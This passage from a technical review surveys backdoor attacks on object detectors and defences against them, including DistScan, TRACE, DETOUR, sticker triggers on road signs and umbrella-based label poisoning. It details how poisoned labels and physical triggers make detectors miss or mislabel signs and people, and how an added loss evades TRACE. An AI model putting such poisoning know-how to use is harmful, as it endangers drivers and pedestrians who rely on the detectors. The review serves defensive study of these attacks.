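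JS(P, R) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ R log(R/M), with M = (P + R)/2,

where the sums run over the classes. The result is 0 for identical distributions. Suppose 70% of the labelled objects are people and 30% are cars. A detector whose raw predictions are 69% people scores about 0.00006 with natural logarithms, while one whose predictions are evenly split scores about 0.02. DistScan flags any detector above a threshold.

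The team tested DistScan on 288 detectors, assuming attackers control training. It separated backdoored from clean detectors with AUROCs of 0.92 to 1.00 for YOLOv5 and 0.91 to 1.00 for Faster R-CNN. The images that worked best differed between the two architectures, which is the most informative result for locating the backdoor. The table gives the average share of detectors that DistScan classified correctly. Half of the detectors were clean, so guessing would give 50%.

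| Detector and dataset | Randomly chosen whole images | Crops showing a single object |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, VOC | 100% | 88.9% |
| YOLOv5, COCO | 96.3% | 95.4% |
| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 67.6% | 96.3% |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 68.5% | 95.4% |

Wang and colleagues explain the difference by what each class head trains on. YOLOv5's class head trains on whole images, while Faster R-CNN's trains on features from proposals, which are more like a picture filled by one object. So in Faster R-CNN, the change is visible in the class head's output when the head receives mostly objects. This doesn't prove that the head's own weights cause the change, because a change in the backbone, which supplies the head's features, would also affect its output.

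The result for Faster R-CNN is also sensitive to the minimum score. Raising it from 0.0005 to 0.001 cut the method's accuracy on COCO from 95.4% to 67.6%, while accuracy for YOLOv5 stayed at 96.3%. With no minimum, the method performed at chance on Faster R-CNN, because every proposal produces a prediction for every class and the counts are equal. The team set the flagging threshold to the value that worked best on the tested detectors, which inflates the accuracies but does not affect the AUROCs. They also kept only backdoors that cut mAP on triggered images to below 5%, so a weak backdoor, such as the one Faster R-CNN may have learned from deleted boxes, could be harder to find.

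The shift may also come from the labels themselves. Wang and colleagues found that attacks with a false class raised the predicted share of that class, and that a disappearance attack lowered the share of the class it hid. A detector that accurately learned the class frequencies of its poisoned training data would do the same. If someone relabels thousands of objects as "person", a detector trained on that dataset will probably predict "person" more often on any image. In that case, the shift would be evidence of label tampering but weak evidence of where the trigger acts.

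Further tests added YOLOv8, DETR and the attacks of Chan and colleagues on VOC. The mean AUROC over the 18 new settings was 0.87, compared with 0.73 for the module gap. The main paper gives no separate figure for DETR.

### A trigger's steady grip on confidence

The methods so far examine a suspect detector, while TRACE, from *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), examines each incoming image and needs only the detector's final boxes and scores. It relies on detectors' tendency to use an object's surroundings as a clue. For example, a banana surrounded by green leaves gets a higher score than the same banana in front of a fire.

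A trigger that makes a phantom "person" appear doesn't depend on its surroundings in this way. In a test that blended 50 unrelated backgrounds into an image, one at a time and at 15% opacity, YOLO's confidence scores for ordinary objects fluctuated, while the trigger's score had a variance of only 0.008. Stop signs score almost as steadily because they all look alike, so TRACE compares each steady object with a reference picture of its class and ignores it if the two look similar enough.

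A disappearance attack leaves no detection score to track, so TRACE pastes a stop sign at many positions in the image as a probe. On a YOLO detector with a disappearance trigger in the centre of the image, the sign's score stayed high near the edges and dropped sharply close to the trigger. When the sign covered the trigger completely, the detector worked normally again. The team calls this the island effect. TRACE combines the two tests into one score per image. The table gives AUROCs on COCO, with triggered images as the positive cases. YOLOv5's mean is calculated from the results for the individual attacks.

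| Detector | Attack that makes a phantom object appear | Disappearance attack | Mean over seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.913 | 0.880 | 0.900 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.770 | 0.856 | 0.849 |
| DETR | 0.825 | 0.857 | 0.824 |

The disappearance results are nearly equal across the three detectors. DETR has neither proposals nor anchors, so a trigger's effect on its neighbourhood doesn't seem to depend on them. Phantom objects are harder to spot in Faster R-CNN and DETR than in YOLOv5, and the main paper doesn't trace the difference to any part of the network.

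For Faster R-CNN, Zhang and colleagues attribute the spatial effect to the proposal network, where a trigger would influence many of about 17,100 anchors at once. This is a supposition, because TRACE does not examine proposals. The activation maps that support it come from YOLO, where activation fades around a disappearance trigger and the response moves to distant parts of the image. The supposition is compatible with the finding that a trigger changes few candidates, because most candidates near an object are already background.

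A backdoor can also work without this steadiness. The team trained detectors with an extra loss that rewards equal variability on triggered and clean images. For the disappearance attack, one setting of that loss cut TRACE's AUROC to 0.576, close to guessing, while the attack still succeeded 75.2% of the time. With the loss almost switched off, the figures were 0.851 and 89.3%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that evading TRACE weakens the attack too much, but hiding three in four objects from a security camera would be enough for many attackers.

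### Located or only supposed

In these studies, replacing a module weakened a backdoor only in two-stage detectors. The class head is the most plausible carrier of the backdoor there, given the module gap and the shifted class counts on crops. The evidence is circumstantial, because the repaired figures are suspect and Zhang did not compare the results with those from a reset proposal network. The drop in proposal scores under the background-trigger attack also suggests that different poisons can act on different parts of the same detector.

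For one-stage detectors, researchers have measured output changes in a few of SSD's candidates, in YOLOv5's class counts, and in YOLOv3's objectness at the patch. Any of these changes could originate in the backbone or in the final layers. To find out which, a researcher could train a clean and a backdoored detector from the same starting weights and swap one part at a time between them. The same method would work for Faster R-CNN and for the backbone, encoder and decoder of a transformer. None of these five studies swapped parts in this way.

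Any claim about which part of a transformer detector carries the trigger's effect is supposition. TRACE and the scanner of Shen and colleagues both work on DETR, but neither compares its backbone, encoder and decoder as possible carriers. None of the five studies tested DINO, the detector that learned most readily from deleted boxes.

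## Attention and object queries in transformer detectors

After the backbone, a transformer detector combines information from the whole image at almost every step, so in principle a trigger in one corner can change what the detector predicts for an object in the opposite corner. Designers of backdoors for transformers often treat this as a special weakness. Experiments on image classifiers gave the idea some support, and a 2026 attack on DETR builds on it.

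### From a patch to a distant prediction

Suppose an image 640 pixels square has a trigger 50 pixels wide in the top left corner and a dog near the bottom right. DETR's convolutional backbone, as Carion and colleagues describe it, shrinks the image by a factor of 32 in each dimension, to a grid of 20 by 20 cells. The trigger covers about two cells in each direction.

The encoder then updates each cell with information from all the others, a step known as self-attention. For cell t it computes a score z_ts against every cell s and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

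A_ts = exp(z_ts) / Σ_u exp(z_tu).

The encoder layer then adds the weighted sum of all the cells' features to cell t. If all 400 scores are equal, each cell supplies 0.25% of what the dog's cell receives. If backdoor training raises the score of one trigger cell in the corner by 6, that cell's weight becomes e⁶/(e⁶ + 399), or about 50%. The dog's own features remain, because the layer only adds to them, but about half of the added information now comes from the trigger cell. DETR has six encoder layers, so the effect can build up.

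In the decoder, the 100 object queries gather features from the encoder's output through a similar weighted sum, called cross-attention. The query that detects the dog can pick up the trigger directly, by giving weight to the corner, or indirectly, from the dog's cells, which the encoder has already altered.

Object queries also exchange information in every decoder layer, which normally helps prevent duplicate detections. A query that responds to the trigger could therefore change the class that another query predicts for the dog, even if that other query does not attend to the corner. After the last layer, a small network predicts a class and a box from each query separately, so any influence between distant parts of the image must occur before that step.

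The second stage of Faster R-CNN has no such exchange, so a trigger outside the dog's proposal can affect the dog's predicted class only through the backbone. Based on its layer sizes, a cell at the end of ResNet-50, a common backbone, can respond to pixels up to a little over 200 away in every direction, but it responds mostly to those near its centre. The dog in the example is further than that from the trigger.

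One-stage convolutional detectors are also limited in how much of the image each prediction can use, though deeper networks cover more of it. Chan and colleagues' corner trigger worked on YOLOv3 about half the time, so a convolutional detector can also learn some long-range backdoors.

Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, showed how strongly a small patch can affect DETR through its encoder, even without a backdoor. They optimised the patch against trained DETR models so that cells across the image would direct their attention to the patch's cell. The patch sat near the top left corner and covered less than 0.64% of the image. They ignored boxes that lay mostly on the patch to exclude purely local damage. On 100 COCO images, mAP fell from 54.4 to about 2 with a ResNet-101 backbone, and from 53.0 to 21.0 with a ResNet-50.

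DINO has no such shared path in its encoder. Each cell gathers features from only K sampled points, with K far smaller than the number of cells:

output_q = Σ_k A_qk · x(p_q + Δp_qk).

Here p_q is the cell's own position, and the network computes the offsets Δp_qk and the weights A_qk from the cell's features. *Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed et al., 2026) points out that no single cell supplies information to all the others under this scheme, so one hijacked cell cannot capture them all. The corner trigger can affect the dog only if a sampled point lands on the trigger, or through intermediate cells over several layers. DINO's queries still exchange information with one another.

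This kind of attention, called deformable attention, is still open to attack. *Corrupting Attention* describes a nearly invisible change to the whole image, computed to disrupt the encoder's attention weights. The change cut the mAP of a DINO model from 56.8 to 1.4, while random noise of the same strength left it at 56.2. In *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches* (2023), small patches reduced the average precision of Deformable DETR, a predecessor of DINO, to zero. Both attacks compute a pattern against an already trained model, so they provide little evidence about how easily training on an ordinary trigger would create the same weakness.

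DINO's high miss rate on triggered traffic signs doesn't require long-range attention either, because the triggers were on the signs themselves.

### The evidence from image classifiers

The idea that transformers are especially sensitive to patch triggers comes from research on classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 pixels wide, and applies attention to them from the first layer.

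Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing*, poisoned less than 10% of three image datasets with a small patch. The attack succeeded on 96% to 98% of triggered images with ViT, the original vision transformer, and on 95% to 97% with BiT, a large convolutional network. The success rate was lower for some smaller convolutional networks, down to 89%, but the rates for ViT and the best convolutional network never differed by more than about 2 percentage points.

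The models differed more when the team randomly deleted patches from the test images. ViT's accuracy on clean images barely fell on two of the three datasets, even with almost half the patches deleted, while the attack's success rate fell sharply after only a few deletions. In the convolutional networks, deletion weakened the backdoor less and reduced clean accuracy more. The team used this difference to build a defence for transformers, which treats an image as probably containing a trigger if its prediction changes too readily when patches are deleted.

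*You Are Catching My Attention* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compared DeiT, another vision transformer, with ResNets on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The researchers fine-tuned each model for one pass through data in which 10% of the images were poisoned. The table gives attack success rates for a white square of 16 pixels and for a cartoon blended faintly over the whole image.

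| Classifier | Square filling one patch | Square straddling four patches | Faint blend (2% in training) | Stronger blend (4% in training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 91.5% | 92.4% | 94.8% | 99.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.1% | 94.6% | 94.7% | 99.9% |
| DeiT-T | 96.3% | 91.1% | 21.2% | 91.5% |
| DeiT-S | 96.3% | 94.0% | 21.6% | 94.8% |

The transformers learned the aligned square slightly better than the ResNets did, but learned the faint blend far worse. They lost 2 to 5 points when the square was moved off the patch grid, while the ResNets lost none. Yuan and colleagues then built the BadViT attack on these modest differences. BadViT optimises a patch to attract attention, then poisons the data with that patch. It succeeded on 100% of triggered images with every transformer in their main test.

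*DetectViT* (2026) reports that in a backdoored transformer classifier, a visible local trigger draws all the attention heads to itself, whereas they normally attend to different parts of the image. Faint triggers spread over the whole image affect different heads in different ways.

These results may not carry over to detectors, which neither Doan and colleagues nor Yuan and colleagues tested in these comparisons. The usual DETR models and many DINO models have a convolutional backbone, which mixes neighbouring pixels before any attention, so the alignment that mattered for DeiT has no clear counterpart. A classifier like ViT also collects its evidence in one class token. A trigger that captures this token controls the whole output, while in a detector it has to change the predictions of separate queries. The background triggers of Cheng and colleagues even made DETR miss objects less often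 than the convolutional detectors.

### How far a trigger works from its trained position

In April 2026, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *DETOUR*, asked whether a DETR backdoor trained with the trigger in one place also responds to it elsewhere. They call this the trigger radiating effect (TRE). To measure it, they slide the trigger across the test images in steps of 50 pixels and average the attack success rate over the 144 positions:

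TRE = (ASR₁ + … + ASR₁₄₄) / 144.

The first experiments used DETR with a small ResNet-18 backbone, trained on VOC 2012 at 640 by 640 pixels. The trigger was always in the top left corner of the poisoned images, and every object in those images was labeled "person".

The effect was weak over the whole image. Triggers 10 to 40 pixels wide gave a TRE of 3.6% to 4.4%. A trigger that always worked at its trained position and never anywhere else would score 0.7%, so either some other positions also worked or the detector sometimes mistook objects for people without the trigger. Liu and colleagues do not report how often the detector makes this mistake without the trigger.

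Trigger size had a much stronger effect closer to the corner. In a fine scan of the top left 80 by 80 pixels, the average success rate rose from 12.8% for a 10-pixel trigger to 51.3% for a 50-pixel one. Liu and colleagues conclude that larger triggers help locally, but the scan is biased towards them. A 50-pixel trigger can move only 30 pixels inside that area, so it always overlaps its trained position, while a 10-pixel trigger can move 70 pixels away.

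In another run, a 50-pixel trigger near the corner succeeded about 83% of the time, whether it moved in steps of 2, 3 or 4 pixels. So the trigger does not need to line up with a grid, which would be expected if the convolutional backbone blurs the boundaries between cells.

Alternating between two training positions raised the TRE from 5.9% to between 17.4% and 47.4%, depending on the pair, but the backdoor still worked mainly near those two positions. Success also depended on trigger size. A trigger that replaced the pixels beneath it and was trained at 50 pixels succeeded 87% of the time at that size, about 70% at 100 pixels and less than 10% at 10 pixels.

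DETR adds a position code to each cell's features, which may be how it learns to respond to a trigger in one corner and ignore it elsewhere. Convolutional networks can also learn position, from the image's borders. In this part of their work, Liu and colleagues announce a comparison with a convolutional network but report results only for DETR, so the experiments do not show that the radiating effect is specific to transformers.

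A high TRE can also come from a damaged detector. When Liu and colleagues added a very faint trigger to the pixels instead of replacing them, the attack seemed to work all over the image. But the detector gave the right label to only 40% to 60% of the objects in clean images, compared with more than 90% for a detector backdoored with a visible trigger. It had learned to label many things "person" whether or not the trigger was there.

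### The DETOUR attack and its baselines

The full attack trains the detector to respond to a trigger of any size in any position. The trigger is a mug that Liu and colleagues photographed from several angles, and they vary its view, size and position in the poisoned images. They control the training but keep DETR's ordinary loss and one-to-one matching. The poisoning rate is 30% for misclassification and 70% for disappearance.

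Liu and colleagues' main experiments use DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone. They report training on COCO, but their results fit the smaller VOC dataset better. Their clean detector has an mAP of 53.8, averaged over IoU thresholds, whereas Jayasundara and colleagues report 42.1 for the same type of model on COCO. Ten epochs of training also took under 13 minutes on one GPU, which would mean processing about 1,500 images per second on COCO.

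The table covers the six attack goals. The fixed patch is BadNets, the standard patch backdoor from image classification, placed only in the top left corner during training. All triggers are 50 pixels wide. mAP uses an overlap cut-off of 0.5, and the detector without a backdoor scored 72.2.

| Attack goal | Fixed patch, trained corner | Fixed patch, all positions | DETOUR, same corner | DETOUR, all positions | Clean mAP with DETOUR |
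|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All objects become "person" | 85.2% | 4.5% | 84.7% | 82.6% | 70.2 |
| Every object gets the next class in the list | 84.8% | 7.3% | 83.1% | 79.1% | 70.0 |
| Phantom objects of one class | 100% | 27.4% | 100% | 99.6% | 72.2 |
| Phantom objects of random classes | 100% | 58.3% | 99.7% | 96.9% | 64.4 |
| Objects of one class vanish | 99.6% | 9.7% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 71.7 |
| All objects vanish | 96.7% | 16.2% | 97.7% | 90.6% | 71.1 |

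When the trigger moves, DETOUR's TRE averages 91.35% over the goals, compared with 20.54% for the fixed patch. The difference, 70.81 percentage points, is given as a 70.81% gain in the abstract. It measures the benefit of training on many trigger positions instead of one.

The abstract also reports a gain of 36.62%, which depends on a much weaker comparison. This figure is also a difference in percentage points, between DETOUR's average success rate of 94.16% and the 57.54% average of three older attacks. One of the three, BadNets, reached 94.37%, slightly more than DETOUR. The other two, Blended and SIG, normally spread a faint picture or stripes over the whole image, but the comparison used only a 50-pixel piece of their pattern in the corner, which lowered the average. With their full-size triggers they reached 64.61% and 60.67%, which would cut the gain to about 21 points.

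The success criteria are also lenient for some goals. For misclassification, an image counts if at least one well-placed box has a wrong class of the required kind, even if the other objects keep their real labels. For phantom objects of random classes, any stray box that overlaps no real object counts. On this goal, the fixed patch scored 58% across all positions and the cut-down Blended trigger scored 57%. These two different attacks probably have similar success rates because an ordinary DETR draws a stray box in about that share of images.

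DETOUR lowered clean mAP by about 2 points on average, but by almost 8 points for phantom objects of random classes. Liu and colleagues report that it preserves clean accuracy better than the baselines. This is true of the three baselines taken together, but the fixed patch lowered clean mAP by only 1.2 points. They did not test any defences.

Liu and colleagues present DETOUR as an answer to earlier DETR backdoors that rely on optimised, barely visible patches in fixed places. The earlier attacks they list include two with published results on DETR, AnywhereDoor and the background-trigger attack of Cheng and colleagues, but neither fits that description well. AnywhereDoor tiles its pattern across the image, and Cheng and colleagues scatter visible patches. Liu and colleagues mark AnywhereDoor in their comparison table as unable to work at arbitrary positions, although their text says it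 can. They ran neither attack as a baseline.

### Does attention carry the backdoor?

The DETOUR experiments measure only the detector's output. They show that one trigger, almost anywhere in the image, can change DETR's boxes and classes. Any claim that the encoder's attention carries this effect, or that particular heads or object queries store the backdoor, is therefore an inference. A misclassification attack counts as successful if it changes one box, so the changed object may often be close enough to the trigger for the backbone alone to explain the change.

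Lovisotto and colleagues tested how much of their adversarial patch's effect on DETR came through a single cell of the backbone's feature map. They passed each image through the backbone with and without the patch. Before the encoder, they replaced the features of one cell, out of at least 625, with those from the clean image. With the ResNet-101 backbone and a patch built only to attract attention, this raised mAP from about 2 to 50.7, close to the 54.4 measured on clean images. When they made the patch in the usual way, by optimising the final output, the same replacement left mAP at about 33, so that patch did its damage through several cells.

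The same procedure would work on a backdoored detector. A researcher would run an image with and without the trigger, then repeat the triggered run with one connection at a time restored to its clean state:

- the attention weights from the object's cells to the trigger's cells in the encoder
- the weights from the object's query to the trigger's cells in the decoder
- the exchange between object queries

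If restoring one connection to its clean values stops the attack, the backdoor depends on that connection. Copying the connection's triggered values into a clean run would then test whether it can set off the backdoor alone. Attention maps are not enough to establish this, because a cell can receive a large weight and still have little effect on the final class.

A fair test should place the object more than about 200 pixels from the trigger, beyond the reach of a ResNet-50 backbone, and include an FCOS detector trained on the same poisoned images for comparison. Swapping only the 100 learned query vectors between a clean DETR and its backdoored counterpart would show whether the queries store the backdoor or only pass it on.

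## From digital patches to real objects in front of a camera

Apart from the T-shirt videos, almost every success rate so far comes from a trigger that software pasted into a finished image. A pasted blue square has sharp edges and the same colour every time, and usually the same size relative to the object. Sunlight, the lens, the sensor, video compression and the detector's own resizing all change how a real blue sticky note on a road sign appears in the network's input, so a detector trained on the pasted square may not respond to the note.

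### What the camera does to a trigger

Distance probably changes the trigger most. Suppose a phone on a dashboard films frames 3,840 pixels wide with a 70-degree horizontal field of view, and the car approaches a sign with a standard 76-millimetre sticky note on it. The note is about 21 pixels wide at 10 metres and about 3.5 at 60. Detectors then shrink the frame. The torchvision versions of FCOS and Faster R-CNN limit the longer side to 1,333 pixels by default, which leaves the note about 7 pixels wide at 10 metres and little more than 1 at 60.

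This could affect the detector families differently. FCOS and YOLOv5 find small objects on a grid with one location every 8 pixels, so the note covers less than one cell even at 10 metres. Faster R-CNN's second stage resizes the features of every proposal to the same small grid, usually 7 by 7. The note then takes up a tenth of the crop's width at any distance, which should make the class head less sensitive to distance as long as the note still shows up in the backbone's features. DINO combines grids of several resolutions, while DETR has only one, much coarser grid, which could make a distant note harder to pick up.

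Tests with pasted triggers show little sign of such differences. In the re-test by Dunnett and colleagues, the background-trigger attack lost 19 to 24 points on Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DINO when the trigger's size differed from its size in training.

An object's angle matters too, though the evidence comes from image classifiers. *Just Rotate it* (2022) describes a backdoor whose trigger is the rotation of the object itself. Rotating a training image in software also rotates the background, whereas a real sign rotates alone. The researchers turned a real stop sign to each trained angle and took 30 photographs per angle. The attack generally worked about as well as on digital images, but at 15 degrees the success rate dropped by roughly 15% to 40%. The researchers suspect outdoor conditions interfere with small rotations.

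Shade changes the colour of a note, and vibration blurs it. With the lens in the example, a shake of a tenth of a degree during one exposure blurs the picture by about 5 pixels, more than the note's width at 60 metres. Compression seems to weaken the trigger less. Dunnett and colleagues compressed test images for FCOS and DINO detectors with the BadDet+ backdoor. At a JPEG quality of 25, which visibly damages the picture, the misclassification attack still succeeded on more than 60% of triggered objects.

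Early papers on backdoors in object detectors did little testing with physical triggers. Luo and colleagues printed their patch, stuck it on a pair of scissors and a mobile phone, and published example pictures of the results with Sparse R-CNN. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) criticises earlier attacks for improving performance only in the digital world. Its attack varies the trigger's size with the size of the object, to imitate distance, and adds the physical noise that the detector handles worst during training.

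### Stickers on signs and cars

Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test in *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors*. They are not the Doan team that studied vision transformers. They filmed 44 videos, totalling more than 32,000 frames, for two tasks. For traffic signs, a phone on the dashboard of a car travelling at 30 to 80 km/h filmed roadside signs from 10 to 60 metres away. For vehicles, a drone filmed moving cars from 20 metres above.

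Doan and colleagues used cheap objects as triggers. They attached sticky notes at the top or bottom of a sign, or beside it, and in other videos used a flower sticker. They put a sticker of a target or a coloured pattern on the roofs of cars. They filmed some scenes in direct sun and others in the shade of trees. In the misclassification attack, the trigger makes the detector classify eight kinds of sign, including "stop", "give way" and "keep left", as a 110 km/h speed limit, and cars as motorcycles. The disappearance attack hides six kinds of sign from the detector.

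According to Dunnett and colleagues' account of this work, detectors that learned a pasted trigger, as in the 2022 misclassification attack, responded poorly to the physical trigger on real signs. Doan and colleagues narrowed the gap with Morph, which divides a poisoned image into a grid and inserts extra triggered objects into empty squares, using photographs of real triggers from a separate collection. The improvement could come from training on the colours and textures that a camera records, or from having more triggered objects in a single scene.

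Morph needs empty space to fill. A road scene with a wide sky has plenty, but a crowded street or a typical COCO photograph has much less. The attacker also has to collect the photographs of triggered objects first.

### Four detectors on the same photographed signs

Dunnett and colleagues tested their four sign detectors on photographed signs that Doan and colleagues had introduced with Morph. They had trained the detectors on pasted blue squares, whereas the photographed signs carried a physical trigger high, low or in both places. The table gives the share of triggered signs that each detector missed, averaged over the three positions. The trigger was in the same position in training and testing.

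| Detector | Deleted boxes | Zero-size boxes | Morph | BadDet+ (training control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.5% | 0.5% | 7.7% | 62.0% |
| FCOS | 14.5% | 15.4% | 15.2% | 59.6% |
| YOLOv5 | 35.5% | 38.1% | 50.7% | 65.6% |
| DINO | 70.3% | 27.1% | 54.9% | 85.2% |

When the attack deletes boxes, the four detectors rank in the same order on photographs as with pasted triggers. With pasted triggers, FCOS missed 59% of signs and YOLOv5 missed 65%, a difference that could easily be chance. On photographs, YOLOv5 missed more than twice as many as FCOS. DINO's miss rate on photographs was about three quarters of its digital rate, YOLOv5's was a little over half and FCOS's was a quarter.

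Some of these misses may not be caused by the backdoor, and Dunnett and colleagues give no miss rate for clean detectors on the photographed signs. If poisoning never makes a detector better at finding signs, the lowest miss rate among its poisoned versions is a rough ceiling for its ordinary misses. Including the versions trained with triggers in random places, the ceiling is 0.5% for Faster R-CNN, 4.6% for DINO, 12.5% for FCOS and 20% for YOLOv5. The backdoor therefore accounts for nearly all of DINO's 70% miss rate and at least 15 points of YOLOv5's 36%. FCOS could have missed almost all of its 14.5% anyway, so deleting boxes may not have given it a working physical backdoor.

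Differences in confidence scores could explain why some backdoors carried over better. Suppose a pasted square lowers the "stop" score from 0.9 to 0.4, but a paler, blurrier note lowers it only to 0.55. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector reports the sign again. If the square lowered the score to 0.05 instead, the note could have a weaker effect and still hide the sign. This explanation would mean that DINO learned the response more strongly than FCOS did. The digital success rates were only weak evidence of that, and Dunnett and colleagues don't publish the scores.

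Training with the trigger at random places on the sign helped little here, although it should prepare a detector for real stickers, which are not placed with pixel precision. With deleted boxes, the rates for FCOS, Faster R-CNN and DINO changed by less than two points, and YOLOv5's fell from 35.5% to 20.1%. However, the photographs contain only a few fixed positions, so they can't measure the benefit of learning the others.

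When the attacker controls training, BadDet+ hides nearly all signs with pasted triggers from every detector. In photographs of signs with physical triggers, it hides 60% to 85%, and DINO is again the most affected. Faster R-CNN loses most of its protection, as it did in the T-shirt experiments. A contractor who controls training can make Faster R-CNN miss three in five physically triggered signs, while an annotator who only deletes boxes can make it miss almost none.

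These percentages don't directly measure danger on the road. A car at 80 km/h covers the 50 metres between the furthest and nearest filming distances in 2.25 seconds, or about 68 frames at 30 frames per second. If DINO missed the sign in 70% of those frames, it would still detect it in about 20. Driving software that tracks objects over time might need only a few detections to register a sign, but if all 20 came in the last few metres, that could be too late. The useful measure would be the distance at which the car first recognises the sign reliably.

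### False labels on photographed signs

Misclassification carried over to photographed signs much better than disappearance did. The next table gives the ASR and the TDR for these signs. The signs that received only the false label matter most for safety. Dunnett and colleagues don't report their share, but if 79.8% of signs have the false label and 81.2% have the real one, at most 18.8% can have the false label alone.

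| Detector | Poisoned labels: ASR, TDR | False label only | BadDet+: ASR, TDR | False label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 94.1%, 99.0% | 0–1% | 89.8%, 26.8% | 63–73% |
| FCOS | 79.8%, 81.2% | 0–19% | 85.2%, 44.4% | 41–56% |
| YOLOv5 | 82.1%, 21.8% | 60–78% | 67.7%, 30.9% | 37–68% |
| DINO | 79.8%, 22.2% | 58–78% | 81.5%, 18.5% | 63–82% |

When attacked with poisoned labels, Faster R-CNN had the highest ASR, but it also kept the real label on 99% of the signs, so nearly every sign got both labels. The car's response then depends on how its software chooses between two boxes in the same place. YOLOv5 and DINO mostly replaced the real label, as they had with pasted triggers. All four detectors kept the real label more often on photographs than on pasted images, with the largest increase for FCOS, from 34% to 81%.

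Faster R-CNN's ASR was less than 2 points lower with photographed triggers than with pasted ones, while the other three detectors lost about 14 points each. Resizing each crop may protect its class head from changes in distance. Alternatively, the detector may give the false class to many signs whether or not they carry a trigger. Poisoning lowered its clean mAP by 6.6 points, more than any other detector's, and the version trained with random placement had a higher ASR on photographs than on pasted triggers (97.8% against 94.0%). Counting false labels on photographed signs without stickers would distinguish between the two explanations.

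BadDet+ raised the share of signs that Faster R-CNN gave only the false label from almost none to at least 63%. On YOLOv5, the added penalty again made the misclassification attack worse, by a wider margin than with pasted triggers.

Morph's results only partly fit its purpose. Its misclassification attack had a higher ASR on photographed signs than on pasted ones for all four detectors. But on the photographs, the older attack with pasted squares had an ASR of 80% to 94%, compared with 42% to 77% for Morph. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that pasted triggers transfer poorly. Dunnett and colleagues started from weights trained on COCO and scaled each trigger to its sign, and either choice might have helped the older attack. They also rebuilt Morph for their benchmark, which could have weakened it.

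For disappearance attacks, pasted triggers did transfer poorly. Morph worked better than deleting boxes on YOLOv5 and slightly better on Faster R-CNN, but no better on FCOS and worse on DINO. So in this benchmark, the gap between digital and physical triggers depends on both the attacker's goal and the detector.

These results come from one set of photographs and one trigger colour, blue. Of the five triggers that Dunnett and colleagues tested digitally with BadDet+, blue had the lowest ASR on both FCOS and DINO and for both goals. Another colour might work better when photographed.

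### Everyday objects as triggers

An attacker can avoid the gap between digital patches and real objects by photographing the real trigger for the training data. Ma and colleagues did this with T-shirts and hats, building a dataset of about 11,800 annotated frames. Their one-stage detectors almost always responded to the real shirt, while Faster R-CNN mostly did not. One-stage detectors were also more susceptible than Faster R-CNN in the sticker experiments, where the attack deleted boxes. Those experiments used a different object and task, and the triggers were only pasted into the training images.

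Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Detector Collapse*, used natural objects such as a basketball to disable the whole detector. One version of the attack overloads it with false detections, and the other makes it miss objects. They report that Faster R-CNN's performance on VOC fell by about 99.9%. As with the zero-size boxes, false detections could account for much of this drop, so the figure is weak evidence of whether Faster R-CNN misses objects more easily than other detectors. VOC also consists of existing photographs, so it can't be used to test a real basketball in front of a camera.

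The gap between digital and physical attacks may be smaller for infrared cameras, because they record heat and a trigger can be a warm or cold patch. *Physical Backdoor* (Yin et al., 2024) reports an ASR of up to 98.21% on digital infrared images and up to 98.38% with real objects at a traffic intersection and in a car park. Both figures are best cases, so they establish only that a physical attack can match a digital one, not how often it does.

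#### A person under an umbrella

In *CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025), the trigger is the position of two objects relative to each other. The main example is a person holding an umbrella overhead. The attacker searches the dataset's labels for pairs in which the top of the person's box lies between the top and bottom of the umbrella's box, and the person's left and right edges lie within the umbrella's width. The attacker then deletes the person's box or relabels the person as "stop sign". Both objects can also be attacked at once, for instance by relabeling the umbrella as "boat" too.

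The attack doesn't alter any images, so the attacker needs only the access an outside annotator has. Of 118,287 COCO images, 1,779 were suitable, which gives a poisoning rate of 1.5%. Zhao and colleagues found that the attack works only if the rate exceeds 0.9%, so if a combination of objects is too rare to exceed that rate, the attacker would have to define the combination more loosely or choose a different pair.

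They tested YOLOv3 and YOLOv8 on nine iPhone videos totalling 17,100 frames, or just under five minutes. Six videos varied the light, the angle through a full circle and the distance from 1 to 17 metres. On these six, the attack succeeded in more than 98% of cases, although the figure in the abstract is 97%. In the other three, people moved the umbrella in and out of position and swapped it for another, and the success rate stayed above 95%.

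Zhao and colleagues credit the geometry, which stays the same when light or distance changes. But a detector receives pixels rather than boxes, so it may instead have learned what a person under an umbrella looks like. A large, familiar object would also be easier to recognise than a small sticker after blurring and resizing, whatever its position. COCO's real photographs probably helped too, since they already show umbrellas in many colours and kinds of weather.

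Both of their detectors are one-stage, so the experiment doesn't compare detector families. The results with shirts and signs suggest that Faster R-CNN would resist the version with deleted boxes and learn the one with false labels. Its second stage would receive at least part of the trigger, because the definition places the person's head inside the umbrella's box and so inside the same crop. Based on the results with signs, DINO would probably learn both versions.

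Such a common trigger also makes the backdoor easier to discover. The detector would miss ordinary pedestrians whenever it rained, and an owner who tried it on a rainy street would notice. Testing on COCO would be less likely to reveal the problem. If these pairs are as common in the 5,000 validation images as in the training images, only about 75 validation images contain one, too few to change mAP much.

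#### Attacks through duplicate removal

*Phantom* (Huo, Ran and colleagues, 2026) also uses interactions between objects as the trigger, but targets non-maximum suppression. For example, suppose two people stand close together and the detector finds them with scores of 0.9 and 0.85. The backdoor could add one large "person" box around both, with a score of 0.95 and enough overlap with each correct box to count as a duplicate. Non-maximum suppression would then keep the large box and delete the two correct ones.

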